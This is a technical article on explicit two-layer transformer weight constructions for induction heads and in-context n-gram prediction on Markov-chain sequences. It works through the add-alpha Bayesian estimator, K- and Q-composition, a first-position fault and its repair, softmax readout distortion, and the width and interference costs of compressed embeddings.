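# Explicit two-layer transformer constructions for induction and in-context n-gram prediction

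## The prediction task and the parts of a transformer it uses

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Current language models use a neural-network architecture called the transformer. An induction head is a component of a transformer that continues patterns from earlier in the same text. If token B came right after token A earlier, and A now appears again, the induction head raises the probability of B.

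Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found these heads in small transformers with two attention layers and worked out how they operate. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that these heads might be the main source of in-context learning, by which they mean the fall in a model's prediction error as it gets further into a text. They describe their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models but mainly correlational for large ones.

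The mechanism is simple enough that researchers have hand-written the weights of a two-layer transformer that implements it. Such a construction proves that the architecture can perform the task and quantifies the resources required. Both results depend on an exact definition of the task.

### From repeating a token to estimating a distribution

The basic task is to predict B after a sequence of the form [..., A, B, ..., A]. Olsson and colleagues turn this into a test by giving a model a repeated sequence of random tokens, so knowledge of which words usually go together can't help. They call a head an induction head if, on such sequences, it attends to positions right after earlier copies of the current token (prefix matching) and its output raises the score of the token at the attended position (copying).

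In longer sequences, A tends to occur several times with different successors, as in [..., A, B, ..., A, C, ..., A]. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) defines an induction head as one that averages over the tokens that followed the earlier A's. If B followed A three times and C once, the output is a distribution with probability 3/4 on B and 1/4 on C.

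Whether 3/4 is a good answer depends on where the sequences come from. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, supplied a source that most later work has kept: a Markov chain, in which the next token depends only on a fixed number k of tokens before it, with a different chain for every sequence. Take a vocabulary of S tokens. The usual recipe for one sequence of length T is:

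1. For each possible context u of k tokens, draw a probability vector $\pi_u$ over the S tokens, independently of all the others, from a Dirichlet distribution.
2. Draw the first k tokens uniformly at random.
3. Draw each later token from $\pi_u$, where u is the k tokens just before it.

The vectors $\pi_u$ are the rows of the transition matrix. A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over probability vectors, and the symmetric version has one parameter, α. At α = 1 all probability vectors are equally likely, while a small α makes rows that put most of their mass on a few tokens more likely. The model receives the sequence but not the matrix, and its training loss is −log of the probability it gave to the token that came next.

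The number k is the *order* of the chain. Papers use different conventions for n and k. A traditional n-gram model predicts a token from the n−1 tokens before it, so order k corresponds to n = k+1, and a bigram model has order 1. Edelman and colleagues use n in this sense but write k for the number of states, which is S here. The "conditional k-gram" in *Transformers on Markov Data*, by Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), conditions on k tokens, so their conditional 1-gram is what others call bigram statistics.

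### Counting in the context

The natural estimate of the next-token distribution is a count. Let u be the last k tokens of the sequence, $(x_{T-k+1}, \dots, x_T)$. Let $N_u(m)$ be the number of positions in the sequence where token m came directly after u, and let $N_u$ be the sum of these counts over all m. The in-context k-gram estimator is

$$\hat p_k(m \mid x_1,\dots,x_T) = \frac{N_u(m)}{N_u}.$$

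It is undefined when u has not occurred before. This becomes common as k grows, because there are $S^k$ possible contexts. With a vocabulary of five tokens and k = 2, a sequence of 64 tokens contains 62 transitions spread over 25 contexts, or about 2.5 per context. At k = 4, the same sequence has 60 transitions for 625 contexts.

The order-1 estimator needs more than counts of single tokens, as a pair of sequences from *From Markov to Laplace* (Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) shows. The sequences 0,1,0,1,0,1 and 0,0,0,1,1,1 both contain three zeros and three ones, and both end in 1. Each earlier 1 is followed by a 0 in the first sequence and by a 1 in the second, so the estimator assigns the next token being 1 a probability of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

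Probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 on the strength of two observations are reckless, and under log loss a single surprise costs infinitely much. The remedy is to add a constant α, called a pseudo-count, to the count of every token:

$$p(m) = \frac{N_u(m)+\alpha}{N_u+\alpha S}.$$

With α = 1 (Laplace's rule), the formula gives 1/4 and 3/4 for the two sequences. It also gives the best possible prediction if α is the parameter of the Dirichlet distribution that generated the rows. Bondaschi and colleagues prove this for two tokens, and the argument extends to any finite vocabulary.

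Let p* be the probability of each next token given the sequence so far, averaged over the transition matrices that might have produced that sequence. Given the sequence, the expected log loss of a prediction f is the entropy of p* plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p* to f. The entropy does not depend on f, and the divergence is zero only when f = p*, so the optimal predictor outputs p*, which is the posterior mean of the row $\pi_u$.

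Because the rows are independent, a token that came after some other context carries no information about $\pi_u$, so only the counts $N_u(m)$ of the tokens that came after u matter. The Dirichlet density of a row with entries $p_m$ is proportional to the product of the $p_m^{\alpha-1}$, and the probability of the observed tokens given that row is the product of the $p_m^{N_u(m)}$. Their product is proportional to a Dirichlet density with parameters $N_u(m)+\alpha$. Integrating $p_m$ against this density gives its mean, which is the add-α formula. The prior thus has the same effect as α imaginary observations of every token after every context.

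Bondaschi and colleagues point out that the proof of this result fails if the first k tokens depend on the matrix, because those tokens then provide some evidence about its rows. Edelman and colleagues draw their first token from the chain's long-run distribution, which depends on the matrix, so the formula is slightly off for their task, but the error becomes negligible as the sequence grows.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) also studies a hierarchical prior, under which rows are dependent because each order-2 row scatters around the order-1 row for its most recent token. Contexts that end in the same token then have similar next-token distributions, so when the full context is rare, evidence from its last token alone helps prediction. The optimal predictor is still a posterior mean, but it no longer has a simple closed form.

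Feder and Urbanke (2026) stress in *Learning Source Structure* that, for any family of sources, the Bayesian predictor that knows the family and the prior uniquely minimises the training loss. They use this predictor to measure how far trained transformers fall short. In one of their sources, each of 16 tokens encodes a pair whose halves follow separate chains, and the encoding changes with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayesian predictor loses 0.0378 bits per token relative to one that knows the chain. A predictor that treats the rows of the transition matrix as independent and adds pseudo-counts loses 0.124 bits. Two trained two-layer transformers lost 0.1430 and 0.1335 bits, about the same as counting, and two eight-layer models with more training lost 0.0402 and 0.0397. Counting with pseudo-counts is optimal for one particular prior but can be well short of optimal for sources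 with more structure.

### Statistics in the weights and statistics in the context

A transformer can also store n-gram statistics in its weights, which is easy to confuse with computing them from the context. Elhage and colleagues describe the extreme case, a transformer with no layers, which maps each token directly to scores for the next one. At best, it reproduces the bigram frequencies of its training text, which are the same for every input. For example, it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

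A table of this kind is useless in the Markov-chain task, because the next sequence will come from a matrix that the network was not trained on. The same weights have to give different answers for the same current token, depending on what followed it earlier in the sequence. If training supplies too few different matrices, or the network is too small, it can memorise the training patterns instead. In *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025) tested transformers on matrices absent from training and found a threshold, in both model size and training-set size, above which the models estimate transitions from the context instead of memorising.

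The prior, however, stays the same from sequence to sequence, so the model can learn it in training and store it in the weights. Feder and Urbanke show this by training one model on coins whose bias is always 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins of any bias, then testing both on the first kind of coin. Over 256 predictions, the first model lost 2.293 bits less than the second, close to the 2.290-bit difference between the corresponding Bayesian predictors. Likewise, in the Markov-chain task, the model has to get the counts from the context but can learn α in training.

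### The transformer, component by component

A transformer keeps one vector of d numbers for each position in the sequence. Elhage and colleagues call this the *residual stream*. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. At the start, each vector holds only an embedding of the token at its position. The constructions almost always use one-hot embeddings, in which token m becomes a vector with a 1 in coordinate m and zeros elsewhere. Two tokens can then be compared with one dot product, which is 1 if they are equal and 0 if they differ. A *slot* is a block of coordinates reserved for one item, such as S coordinates for the current token and another S for the previous one.

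Information moves between positions only through attention heads. Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position i. A head has four matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ acts on the position that receives information, the key matrix $W_K$ and the value matrix $W_V$ act on the positions that supply it, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps the result back into the residual stream. The head first computes a score for each pair of positions,

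$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) + r_{i-j},$$

where $r_{i-j}$ is a relative position bias, a learned number that depends only on the distance between the two positions. It then converts the scores into weights with a softmax,

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}} \quad (j \le i),$$

and adds the weighted sum $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$ to the residual stream at position i. The attention is causal: no position receives anything from later ones. Several heads in the same layer work in parallel, and their outputs simply add up.

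The four matrices enter these formulas only as two products, $W_Q^\top W_K$ in the score and $W_O W_V$ in the content that moves. Replacing $W_Q$ by $MW_Q$ and $W_K$ by $(M^{-1})^\top W_K$, for any invertible $M$, leaves every score unchanged. A construction can therefore specify one matrix for matching positions and one for copying content, without choosing their factors. The rank of each product can't exceed the dimension of the head, which is often 64 or 128 in practice.

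Softmax gives every permitted position some weight because the exponential is never zero. Multiplying all the scores by a growing constant shifts the weight towards the highest-scoring positions, and in the *hard-attention limit* they share all of it equally. If these positions are exactly those that follow an earlier copy of the context u, the equally weighted average of their one-hot tokens is $N_u(m)/N_u$ for each m, which is the k-gram estimate.

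The relative position bias is one of several ways to encode position, and the choice affects the size of a construction. D'Angelo and colleagues use the scalar bias above. Edelman and colleagues add a distance-dependent vector to the query, and Rajaraman and colleagues add such vectors to both keys and values. Nichani and colleagues give each position its own one-hot vector alongside the token, so their residual stream starts with S + T coordinates and its width grows with sequence length.

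After the last layer, an unembedding matrix maps the residual stream to one score per token, and a standard language model applies a softmax to turn these scores into probabilities. The constructions tend to omit this softmax because their second layer already outputs a probability vector, which another softmax would distort. Rajaraman and colleagues instead apply a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves probabilities unchanged.

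Standard transformers also contain MLPs and layer normalisation. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network with a nonlinear step that acts on each position separately. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales the vector at each position to a fixed mean and spread. Elhage and colleagues leave both out of their toy models. They omit MLPs because they had made little progress in understanding them, and layer normalisation because the neighbouring weights can absorb it, up to a varying scale factor. The simplest constructions also use only attention. The scale factor can be useful, however. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) uses MLPs and layer normalisation to measure a vector's length, a step in handling any order k with a single head per layer.

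### Why two layers: K-composition

When a single attention layer processes the two binary sequences above, the score between the final position and an earlier position j depends on the final token, the token at j and the distance between them, but not on the token at j−1. The score therefore lacks the information needed to identify relevant positions, since a position is relevant because of the token before it. In the experiments of Bondaschi and colleagues, a single-layer transformer fails at the Markov-chain task, while a two-layer one comes close to the add-α prediction. One layer could in principle perform the basic induction task, but it would have to be exponentially wider than a two-layer network, according to a result by Sanford and colleagues that *What One Cannot, Two Can* cites.

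In a two-layer transformer, a *previous-token head* in the first layer can copy the token at position j−1 into a slot at position j. A *matching head* in the second layer then computes its keys from that slot and its queries from the current token. Its score at position j can be high when the token at j−1 equals the current token, and it copies the token at j, which followed that earlier occurrence. Elhage and colleagues call this *K-composition*, since the keys of a later head depend on what an earlier head wrote. They also define *Q-composition*, where the earlier output feeds the queries, and *V-composition*, where it feeds the values and so changes what the later head moves. They describe K-composition with a previous-token head as the minimal way to make an induction head.

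For order k, the stored context must be longer. Rajaraman and colleagues define an *order-k induction head* as one whose attention from the last position is largest exactly at the positions preceded by the same k tokens that end the sequence. In the hard-attention limit, such a head yields the in-context k-gram estimator.

An ordinary transformer adds head outputs to a shared vector, so items written to the same coordinates get mixed together. *Learning Transformer Programs (2023)* avoids this by making each module write to its own subspace. Nichani and colleagues formalized this idea as the *disentangled transformer*, which has no MLPs and appends each head's output to the residual stream instead of adding it. It merges the query and key matrices into one and moves the work of the value matrices to later layers. Each layer with m heads multiplies the size of the stream by 1 + m. With 10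 tokens, 20 positions and one head per layer, the vector at each position grows from 30 numbers to 60 after the first layer and 120 after the second.

Nichani and colleagues prove that disentangled and ordinary attention-only transformers are equivalent, provided the width may grow in this way. Adding a vector to an empty slot has the same effect as appending it, so a construction in either form can be translated into the other. This equivalence does not determine where a trained network will put its slots. Elhage and colleagues note that one can rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that acts on it, without changing any output. After such a rotation, the previous token is no longer stored in a single block of S coordinates.

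## The basic construction, weight by weight

For order 1, a residual stream with three slots of S coordinates each is enough. Slot 1 holds the current token, slot 2 receives the previous token, and slot 3 receives the prediction. Write $t_i$ for the token at position i and $e_m$ for the one-hot vector of token m, which leaves $x_i$ free for the residual stream. Before the first layer,

$$x_i = (e_{t_i},\ 0,\ 0).$$

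Each of the two layers has one head. The matrices below are 3 × 3 grids of S × S blocks, with one block row and one block column per slot, and I is the identity.

### Layer 1: the previous-token head

This head ignores what the tokens are. Its query and key matrices are zero, so the score between two positions is just the relative position bias. Set that bias to a large number λ at distance 1 and to zero at every other distance:

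$$W_Q^\top W_K = 0, \qquad r_1 = \lambda, \qquad W_O W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ I & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Position i then has one score of λ and i − 1 scores of zero, and the softmax gives position i − 1 a weight of $e^\lambda/(e^\lambda + i - 1)$. With λ = 10, that is 99.6% at position 100. The value-output matrix takes slot 1 of the attended position and adds it to slot 2 of the receiving one. As λ grows, the residual stream at every position from the second onwards approaches

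$$x_i = (e_{t_i},\ e_{t_{i-1}},\ 0).$$

### Layer 2: the matching head

The second head has no position bias. Its two matrices are

$$W_Q^\top W_K = \beta \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ I & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the first matrix, rows stand for slots of the query position and columns for slots of the key position, so its nine blocks are the nine comparisons the head could make. The only nonzero block is an identity that compares the query's current token with the key's previous token. This comparison relies on K-composition, because layer 1 writes the previous token into slot 2 of the key. If the identity were one block to the left, the head would find earlier copies of A and copy A itself, and the network would predict A after A.

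One way to factor the first matrix is $W_Q = \beta\,(I\ \ 0\ \ 0)$ and $W_K = (0\ \ I\ \ 0)$. Either way, the score from the last position T to an earlier position j is

$$s_{Tj} = \beta\, e_{t_T}^\top e_{t_{j-1}},$$

which is β if the token before j equals the current token and zero if it doesn't. β is therefore the matching strength. The head copies the token at j from slot 1 into slot 3, and the readout matrix $(0\ \ 0\ \ I)$ returns slot 3. Slot 3 has to be separate, since a head that wrote its result into slot 1 would add it to the current token already there.

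### Why the hard-attention limit gives the estimator

Let u be the current token $t_T$, and suppose for now that the sequence doesn't begin with u. The matching positions are those j between 2 and T with $t_{j-1} = u$. There are $N_u$ of them, and suppose there is at least one. Each has score β, and the other $T - N_u$ positions have score zero, so the attention weights are

$$a_{Tj} = \frac{e^\beta}{N_u e^\beta + T - N_u}\ \text{ at a match}, \qquad a_{Tj} = \frac{1}{N_u e^\beta + T - N_u}\ \text{ elsewhere}.$$

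As β goes to infinity, the first weight tends to $1/N_u$ and the second to zero. Slot 3 becomes the plain average of the one-hot vectors $e_{t_j}$ over the matches, which is the in-context 1-gram estimator $N_u(m)/N_u$.

The last position may match itself. This happens when the sequence ends in two copies of u, and it is correct because the sequence then contains a transition from u to u.

The proof sends λ to infinity before β. This order matters because at finite λ, slot 2 holds the previous token plus a small amount of other tokens, so the scores at different matches differ by up to about $\beta T e^{-\lambda}$. If β grows while λ stays fixed, these differences grow too, and the softmax concentrates on the match whose slot 2 has the least of the other tokens instead of averaging over all matches. λ and β can also grow together, as long as $\beta T e^{-\lambda}$ goes to zero.

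### The published versions

Proposition 2.2 of Edelman and colleagues uses the same three slots, but its matrices don't multiply as printed. Their definitions give every query, key and value matrix S rows and 3S columns, and put the residual stream on the left as a row vector. This works for the first layer's value matrix, $(0\ \ I\ \ 0)$, which takes a one-hot vector of length S and places it in slot 2. After the first layer, the vectors have 3S entries, so the second layer's products are undefined. Transposing the second layer's query and key matrices makes them pick out slots 1 and 2, as intended. A transpose doesn't fix the value matrix $(0\ \ 0\ \ I)$, which writes to slot 3 but doesn't select a slot to read from. Multiplying it on the left by $(I\ \ 0\ \ 0)^\top$ makes it read from slot 1. Padding the embeddings to length 3S and enlarging the first layer's matrices to fit then gives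 the weights above. The proposition still holds, since the error is only in the notation.

Edelman and colleagues also make their first layer depend on position differently. They add a vector of ones to the query when the key is one step back. This vector has the same dot product with every one-hot key, so adding it has the same effect as the scalar bias λ.

In Theorem 4.1, Rajaraman and colleagues put the position signal in the keys. Each embedding has two extra coordinates that always equal 1, for a width of 3S + 2 (their proof gives 2S + 2 at one point, but the vector printed beside it has 3S + 2 entries). A position vector cancels one of these constants in every key except the one at distance 1. In layer 2 the constants raise all scores equally, which doesn't change the softmax output. Rajaraman and colleagues multiply all embeddings by a single number κ, which makes λ and β both equal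 to κ², and let κ grow. This satisfies the condition on the two limits.

Construction 1 of Nichani and colleagues is the disentangled version. Each position starts with a one-hot token and a one-hot position, and the two attention matrices are

$$\tilde A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & A^{(1)} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & \beta_2 I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

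The blocks of the first matrix correspond to token and position, and those of the second to token, position, copied token and copied position. $A^{(1)}$ has one entry for each pair of positions. The entry is $\beta_1$ wherever the column is the "parent" of the row, meaning the position whose token determines what the row's token depends on. For a Markov chain, the parent is the previous position, so these entries lie directly below the diagonal. The same construction handles any other fixed pattern with one parent per position, such as a sequence of input–output pairs in which each even position depends on the odd one before it. A relative bias could not express the input–output pattern, because it is the same at every position.

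The disentangled transformer has no value matrices, so its second head averages the entire vectors at the matching positions. The output matrix then extracts the token part. Because averaging is linear, extracting the token part after averaging gives the same result as extracting it before.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built transformer components, treats induction as a task with a single-token answer. One variant returns the token that most recently followed the current token, and the other returns the token that followed it most often. On A B A C A, the most recent successor of A is C. B and C tie for most frequent, and the alphabetical tie-breaking rule gives B. The estimator assigns each a probability of 1/2.

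To get the most recent successor, Yang and colleagues add a term to the scores that increases with position but is too small to raise a non-match above a match. Their text swaps the letters for query and key here, but the intended comparison is clear from the indices. With the weights above, a slight penalty on distance in layer 2 would have the same effect. To get the most frequent successor, they count every pair of tokens separately and compare the counts with an MLP. The estimator is simpler, since the largest entry of slot 3 already belongs to the most frequent successor.

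### A worked sequence

Take the sequence A B A C A B A, with a vocabulary of A, B and C. After layer 1, the weights above produce these contents, and the last line gives the score from position 7:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 (current token) | A | B | A | C | A | B | A |
| Slot 2 (previous token) | A | A | B | A | C | A | B |
| Score from position 7 | β | β | 0 | β | 0 | β | 0 |

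A occurs three times before the end, followed by B, C and B at positions 2, 4 and 6. Equal attention to these three positions gives B a probability of 2/3 and C a probability of 1/3, as the estimator requires.

However, position 1 has a fourth score of β in the table, because its slot 2 contains an A even though no token precedes it. The four positions share the attention equally, so the output is A 1/4, B 1/2 and C 1/4, even though A never follows A in the sequence.

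### The fault at position 1 and its repair

Under causal attention, position 1 can attend only to itself. A softmax over a single score is always 1, regardless of λ or the query and key matrices. The previous-token head therefore copies the first token into slot 2 of position 1, as if it were the preceding token.

The error appears only when the sequence begins with the token u that also ends it, which is why the proof above set that case aside. The output for token m is then

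$$\frac{N_u(m) + \mathbb{1}[m = u]}{N_u + 1},$$

where the indicator is 1 for m = u and zero otherwise. This is the estimate after one imaginary transition from u to u. It resembles a pseudo-count, but a true pseudo-count goes to every token equally: adding 1 to each count in the worked sequence gives A 1/6, B 1/2 and C 1/3. The probability that the fault moves to the wrong place is at most $1/(N_u+1)$, so it fades as the sequence gets longer.

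That may be why the published proofs pass over it. Rajaraman and colleagues state their attention formulas for positions after the first and start their sums at position 2, although position 1 is still in the softmax. Nichani and colleagues give a formula for the score of a position without a parent, which assigns position 1 the full $\beta_2$ whenever its token equals the last token. But they then average only over positions that have a matching parent. They claim approximate equality, which is true for long sequences, but the hard-attention limit alone doesn't make the output exact.

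The simplest repair is to add a start token with an all-zero embedding at a new position 0. Position 1 then attends to the start token and copies its zeros into slot 2. Both positions have a score of zero in layer 2, and the output for the worked sequence is exactly 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C. The start token also makes the proof hold for every sequence in which the current token has occurred before. The width stays at 3S.

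If the residual stream contains one-hot positions, as in the construction of Nichani and colleagues, the second attention matrix can correct the fault with entries of $-\beta_2$ in the column for position 1 of the block that pairs the query's token with the key's position. These entries lower the score of position 1 to zero or below.

Yang and colleagues avoid the problem with a more complex previous-token component that outputs zero at position 1. They give each position i the number $(-1)^i$ and use attention that selects the rightmost of the top-scoring positions. One head scores even positions highest and another scores odd positions highest, so for any i after the first, one of them selects i − 1. An MLP uses the parity of i to choose between them. Another head marks position 1 by averaging an alternating series of 1 and −1, whose running mean is 1 at the first position and at most 1/3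 afterwards. They note that attending to the previous token is much easier under a strict causal mask, which stops a position from attending to itself, although the first position then has nothing to attend to and needs its own rule.

### When nothing matches

In every sequence, the estimator is undefined at the first appearance of each distinct token, but the network must still output something.

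With the weights above, all scores are zero at such a position, so the softmax spreads its weight evenly over the context, however large β is, and slot 3 receives the frequencies of single tokens. After A B A C, for example, the prediction is A 1/2, B 1/4 and C 1/4. For Markov chains with independent rows, the prediction should instead be 1/S for every token, which is what the add-α formula gives with no observations. Single-token frequencies might be a reasonable guess in ordinary text, where words that have appeared once tend to reappear.

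The published constructions differ on what happens when there is no match. Rajaraman and colleagues assume that a match exists. Yang and colleagues' network predicts the current token, because when all scores are equal it selects the rightmost position, which is the current one.

The construction of Nichani and colleagues happens to give the same answer. They draw the last token of each sequence independently of the rest, so the last position has no parent. Their first layer fills the parent's slot with an average of the whole sequence, which includes at least one copy of the current token. If nothing else matches, the last position has the only positive score, and in the hard-attention limit the head copies the current token with certainty.

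Elhage and colleagues observed another solution in trained models, where induction heads that find no match attend to a special token at the start of the text. The vector a head copies from that token is small, so the head has almost no effect.

A start token can play this part in the hand-written construction too, and can return the uniform distribution at the same time. Instead of zeros, give it the embedding

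$$x_0 = \left(\tfrac{1}{S}\mathbf{1},\ c\,\mathbf{1},\ 0\right), \qquad 0 < c < 1 - \tfrac{1}{S},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of S ones. In layer 1, position 0 attends to itself and adds 1/S to each entry of its slot 2, and position 1 copies the value 1/S into its own. The layer-2 scores are then β at a true match, $\beta(c + 1/S)$ at the start token, β/S at position 1 and zero everywhere else. If there is a match, it outscores the start token and the estimator is unchanged. Otherwise the start token has the highest score, and the head copies its slot 1, which is the uniform distribution. One well-chosen embedding thus settles both the boundary and the missing match.

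### The other route: Q-composition

The same task has a second two-layer solution, which uses Q-composition. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. In the second solution, the first layer contains a *duplicate-token head*, which attends from the current position to an earlier copy of the current token and retrieves that copy's position. The second head uses this position to form its query, attends to the position one step later, and copies the token there.

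Its weights need slots for the token, the position, a pointer and the output. Let $p_i$ be the one-hot vector of position i, so that the stream starts as $(e_{t_i}, p_i, 0, 0)$. The layer-1 head compares token with token and copies the position slot into the pointer slot. In the hard-attention limit, the pointer at the last position is the average of $p_j$ over all copies of u. There are $N_u + 1$ of these, because the last token always matches itself. Layer 2 applies a shift matrix R with $R p_j = p_{j+1}$ to the pointer and compares the result with the position slot of each key. The score is

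$$s_{Tj} = \frac{\beta_2}{N_u + 1}\ \text{ if } t_{j-1} = u, \qquad s_{Tj} = 0\ \text{ otherwise}.$$

In the worked sequence, the pointer puts weight 1/4 on each of positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. The shift moves these weights to 2, 4, 6 and 8. Position 8 doesn't exist yet, so the attention falls on 2, 4 and 6, and the output is again 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C. Position 1 causes no problem here, since only weight on position 0 could shift to it.

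The drawback is a weaker signal. Under K-composition, every match scores the full β, however many there are. Here the matches share one pointer, so after 99 earlier copies of u, each match scores only a hundredth of $\beta_2$. The second head therefore needs larger weights when the token has occurred more often.

This route also needs positions that a head can copy. Elhage and colleagues mention it as an option for models whose residual stream contains position embeddings, and note that rotary attention does not allow it because it applies position only inside the attention score. The relative bias in the construction above does not allow it either. The walkthrough *Induction heads—illustrated* explains that in a transformer variant that adds position embeddings to the inputs of queries and keys but not values, position can affect where a head attends, but no head can move it to another token.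 A transformer might compute positions itself and store them in the stream, though the walkthrough's author knew of no induction heads that had formed that way. The author also had the impression that Q-composition heads form less readily than K-composition heads because they have to do arithmetic on positions.

Li and colleagues are interested in this second route because it resembles a model of how people recall lists of words. In that model, a slowly changing context vector takes the place of the position embedding. Seeing a word again brings back the context in which it first appeared, which in turn brings back the word that came next.

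### Probabilities where a softmax expects logits

Slot 3 ends up holding probabilities, but the final softmax of a standard language model outputs a distribution p only if its *logits* (input scores) equal log p plus any constant. The softmax would turn slot 3 of the worked sequence, (0, 2/3, 1/3), into about (0.23, 0.45, 0.32).

The distortion gets worse with vocabulary size. Entries between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1, so no token can have more than e ≈ 2.72 times the probability of another. With 50,000 tokens, a token that the circuit predicts with certainty would get a probability of 0.005%.

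Multiplying slot 3 by a constant g in the readout only partly helps. Near the uniform distribution, log p rises by about S for each unit of p, which suggests g = S. For the worked sequence, g = 3 gives (0.09, 0.67, 0.24), which is close to the estimator. But the correct gap between two logits is the logarithm of a ratio, and the readout can only produce a multiple of a difference. With 50 tokens and g = 50, the same estimate of 2/3 against 1/3 puts the two logits almost 17 apart, and C gets a probability of less than one in ten million. As g goes to infinity, the network puts all its probability on the most frequent successor, which is the second task of Yang and colleagues. The mismatch doesn't matter for that task, because a softmax preserves the order of its inputs.

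Rajaraman and colleagues avoid the problem with their ReLU output, and other theoretical papers change the loss. Nichani and colleagues treat the output as a probability and add a small ε to it inside the logarithm, which keeps the loss finite. Edelman and colleagues train their experimental models with the usual cross-entropy, but their theory uses a margin loss, which requires only that the correct token's score exceed the others by a set amount.

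To keep the standard softmax, one can add an MLP after the second layer. According to Yang and colleagues, a ReLU network can compute any continuous piecewise-linear function with finitely many pieces exactly, so it can approximate log(p + ε) for each token as closely as desired. The softmax then returns

$$\frac{\hat p(m) + \varepsilon}{1 + S\varepsilon},$$

which is close to the estimator for small ε and never zero.

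This is still not the add-α prediction. Because $\hat p(m) = N_u(m)/N_u$, ε acts as a pseudo-count of $\varepsilon N_u$, which grows with $N_u$ when it should stay fixed. The right correction depends on $N_u$, which slot 3 doesn't contain. In the hard-attention limit, the weights on the matches always add up to 1, so three observations and three hundred in the same proportions produce the same values in slot 3.

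## Width, weight size and numerical precision

The construction gives every token its own coordinate in each slot and sends λ and β to infinity. A real network has a residual stream much narrower than its vocabulary, finite weights and rounded arithmetic. Each of these limits introduces an error that is simple enough to calculate.

### Counting coordinates

The published widths are 3S for Edelman and colleagues, 3S + 2 for Rajaraman and colleagues, and S + T before the first layer for Nichani and colleagues. With S = 3 tokens and T = 1,000 positions, these widths are 9, 11 and 1,003, and the width for Nichani and colleagues grows to 4,012 after two layers. With one-hot tokens, the 3S + 2 version doesn't need its two constants, because the entries of slot 1 always add up to 1, so a query or key matrix can get a constant by summing them.

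The construction can also do without the third slot if a small error is acceptable. The matching head multiplies its average by a large number K before adding it to slot 1, and the readout divides by K. The current token, which is already in slot 1, then adds only 1/K to the output. In *How Transformers Get Rich*, Wang, E and colleagues (2024) prove a version of the construction with width 2d for tokens that are vectors of d numbers, which would be 2S for one-hot tokens.

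These widths suit the Markov-chain experiments, where S is often 2 or 3. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a width of 3S would be 150,000, but language models with vocabularies that large typically have streams of at most a few thousand coordinates.

### Fewer coordinates than tokens

One-hot vectors are exactly orthogonal, so only d of them fit in d dimensions. Far more vectors fit if they only need to be *nearly* orthogonal. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) give each token a random vector whose d entries are Gaussian with variance 1/d. Each vector's dot product with itself is close to 1, and its dot product with another token's vector is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in size.

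They also do without slots. Multiplying an embedding by a random matrix yields a new vector that is nearly orthogonal to all the original ones, so it can share their coordinates. Let $u_m$ be the embedding of token m and let R be a random rotation. If the previous-token head applies R to what it copies, the stream at position i becomes

$$x_i = u_{t_i} + R\,u_{t_{i-1}},$$

and the matching head can use $W_Q^\top W_K = \beta R^\top$. Multiplying out the score gives $\beta\, u_{t_T}^\top u_{t_{j-1}}$, which is the comparison the head needs, plus three cross terms of about $\beta/\sqrt d$ each.

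This interference distorts counting because two of the cross terms depend on the token at position j, which is the successor the head copies. Matches followed by B therefore get a different score from matches followed by C, and the difference has a standard deviation of $2\beta/\sqrt d$. With d = 1,000 and β = 11.5, that is 0.73, so a typical pair of successors differs in weight by a factor of about two per occurrence. Raising β makes the imbalance worse, and in the hard-attention limit the head copies only the successor with the most favourable interference. Keeping the typical imbalance to 10% at β = 11.5 would take about 53,000 dimensions, which is more than the number of tokens in a 50,000-token vocabulary.

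Bietti and colleagues avoid this problem because each trigger token in their task has a single fixed successor within a sequence. There is no distribution to estimate, and unequal weights on identical successors do no harm. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) uses random embeddings but removes interference by assuming that the dot product of any two is exactly zero. That is possible only if there are no more vectors than dimensions, so the embeddings need as much width as in the one-hot construction.

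A better compromise is to keep separate slots and compress each one. Yang and colleagues describe embeddings with m entries of $\pm 1/\sqrt m$, with the signs chosen at random. Each embedding has length exactly 1 and the cross terms between slots vanish, so every match scores exactly β whatever follows it. Interference affects only the non-matches, which score up to ηβ instead of zero, where η is the largest dot product between the embeddings of two different tokens. For 50,000 tokens and η = 1/4, their formula gives about 2,200 coordinates per slot, with a one-in-50,000 chance that a random draw fails. The gap between matches and non-matches shrinks from β to 3β/4, so β has to rise by a third to restore it.

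The matching head can be narrower still. Its score matrix in the one-hot construction has rank S, far above the usual head dimension of 64 or 128. If tokens are instead represented by random sign vectors in 128 dimensions, scaled to unit length, the closest of 49,999 other tokens typically has a dot product of about 0.4 with a given token, so a match still scores about 0.6β higher than the closest non-match.

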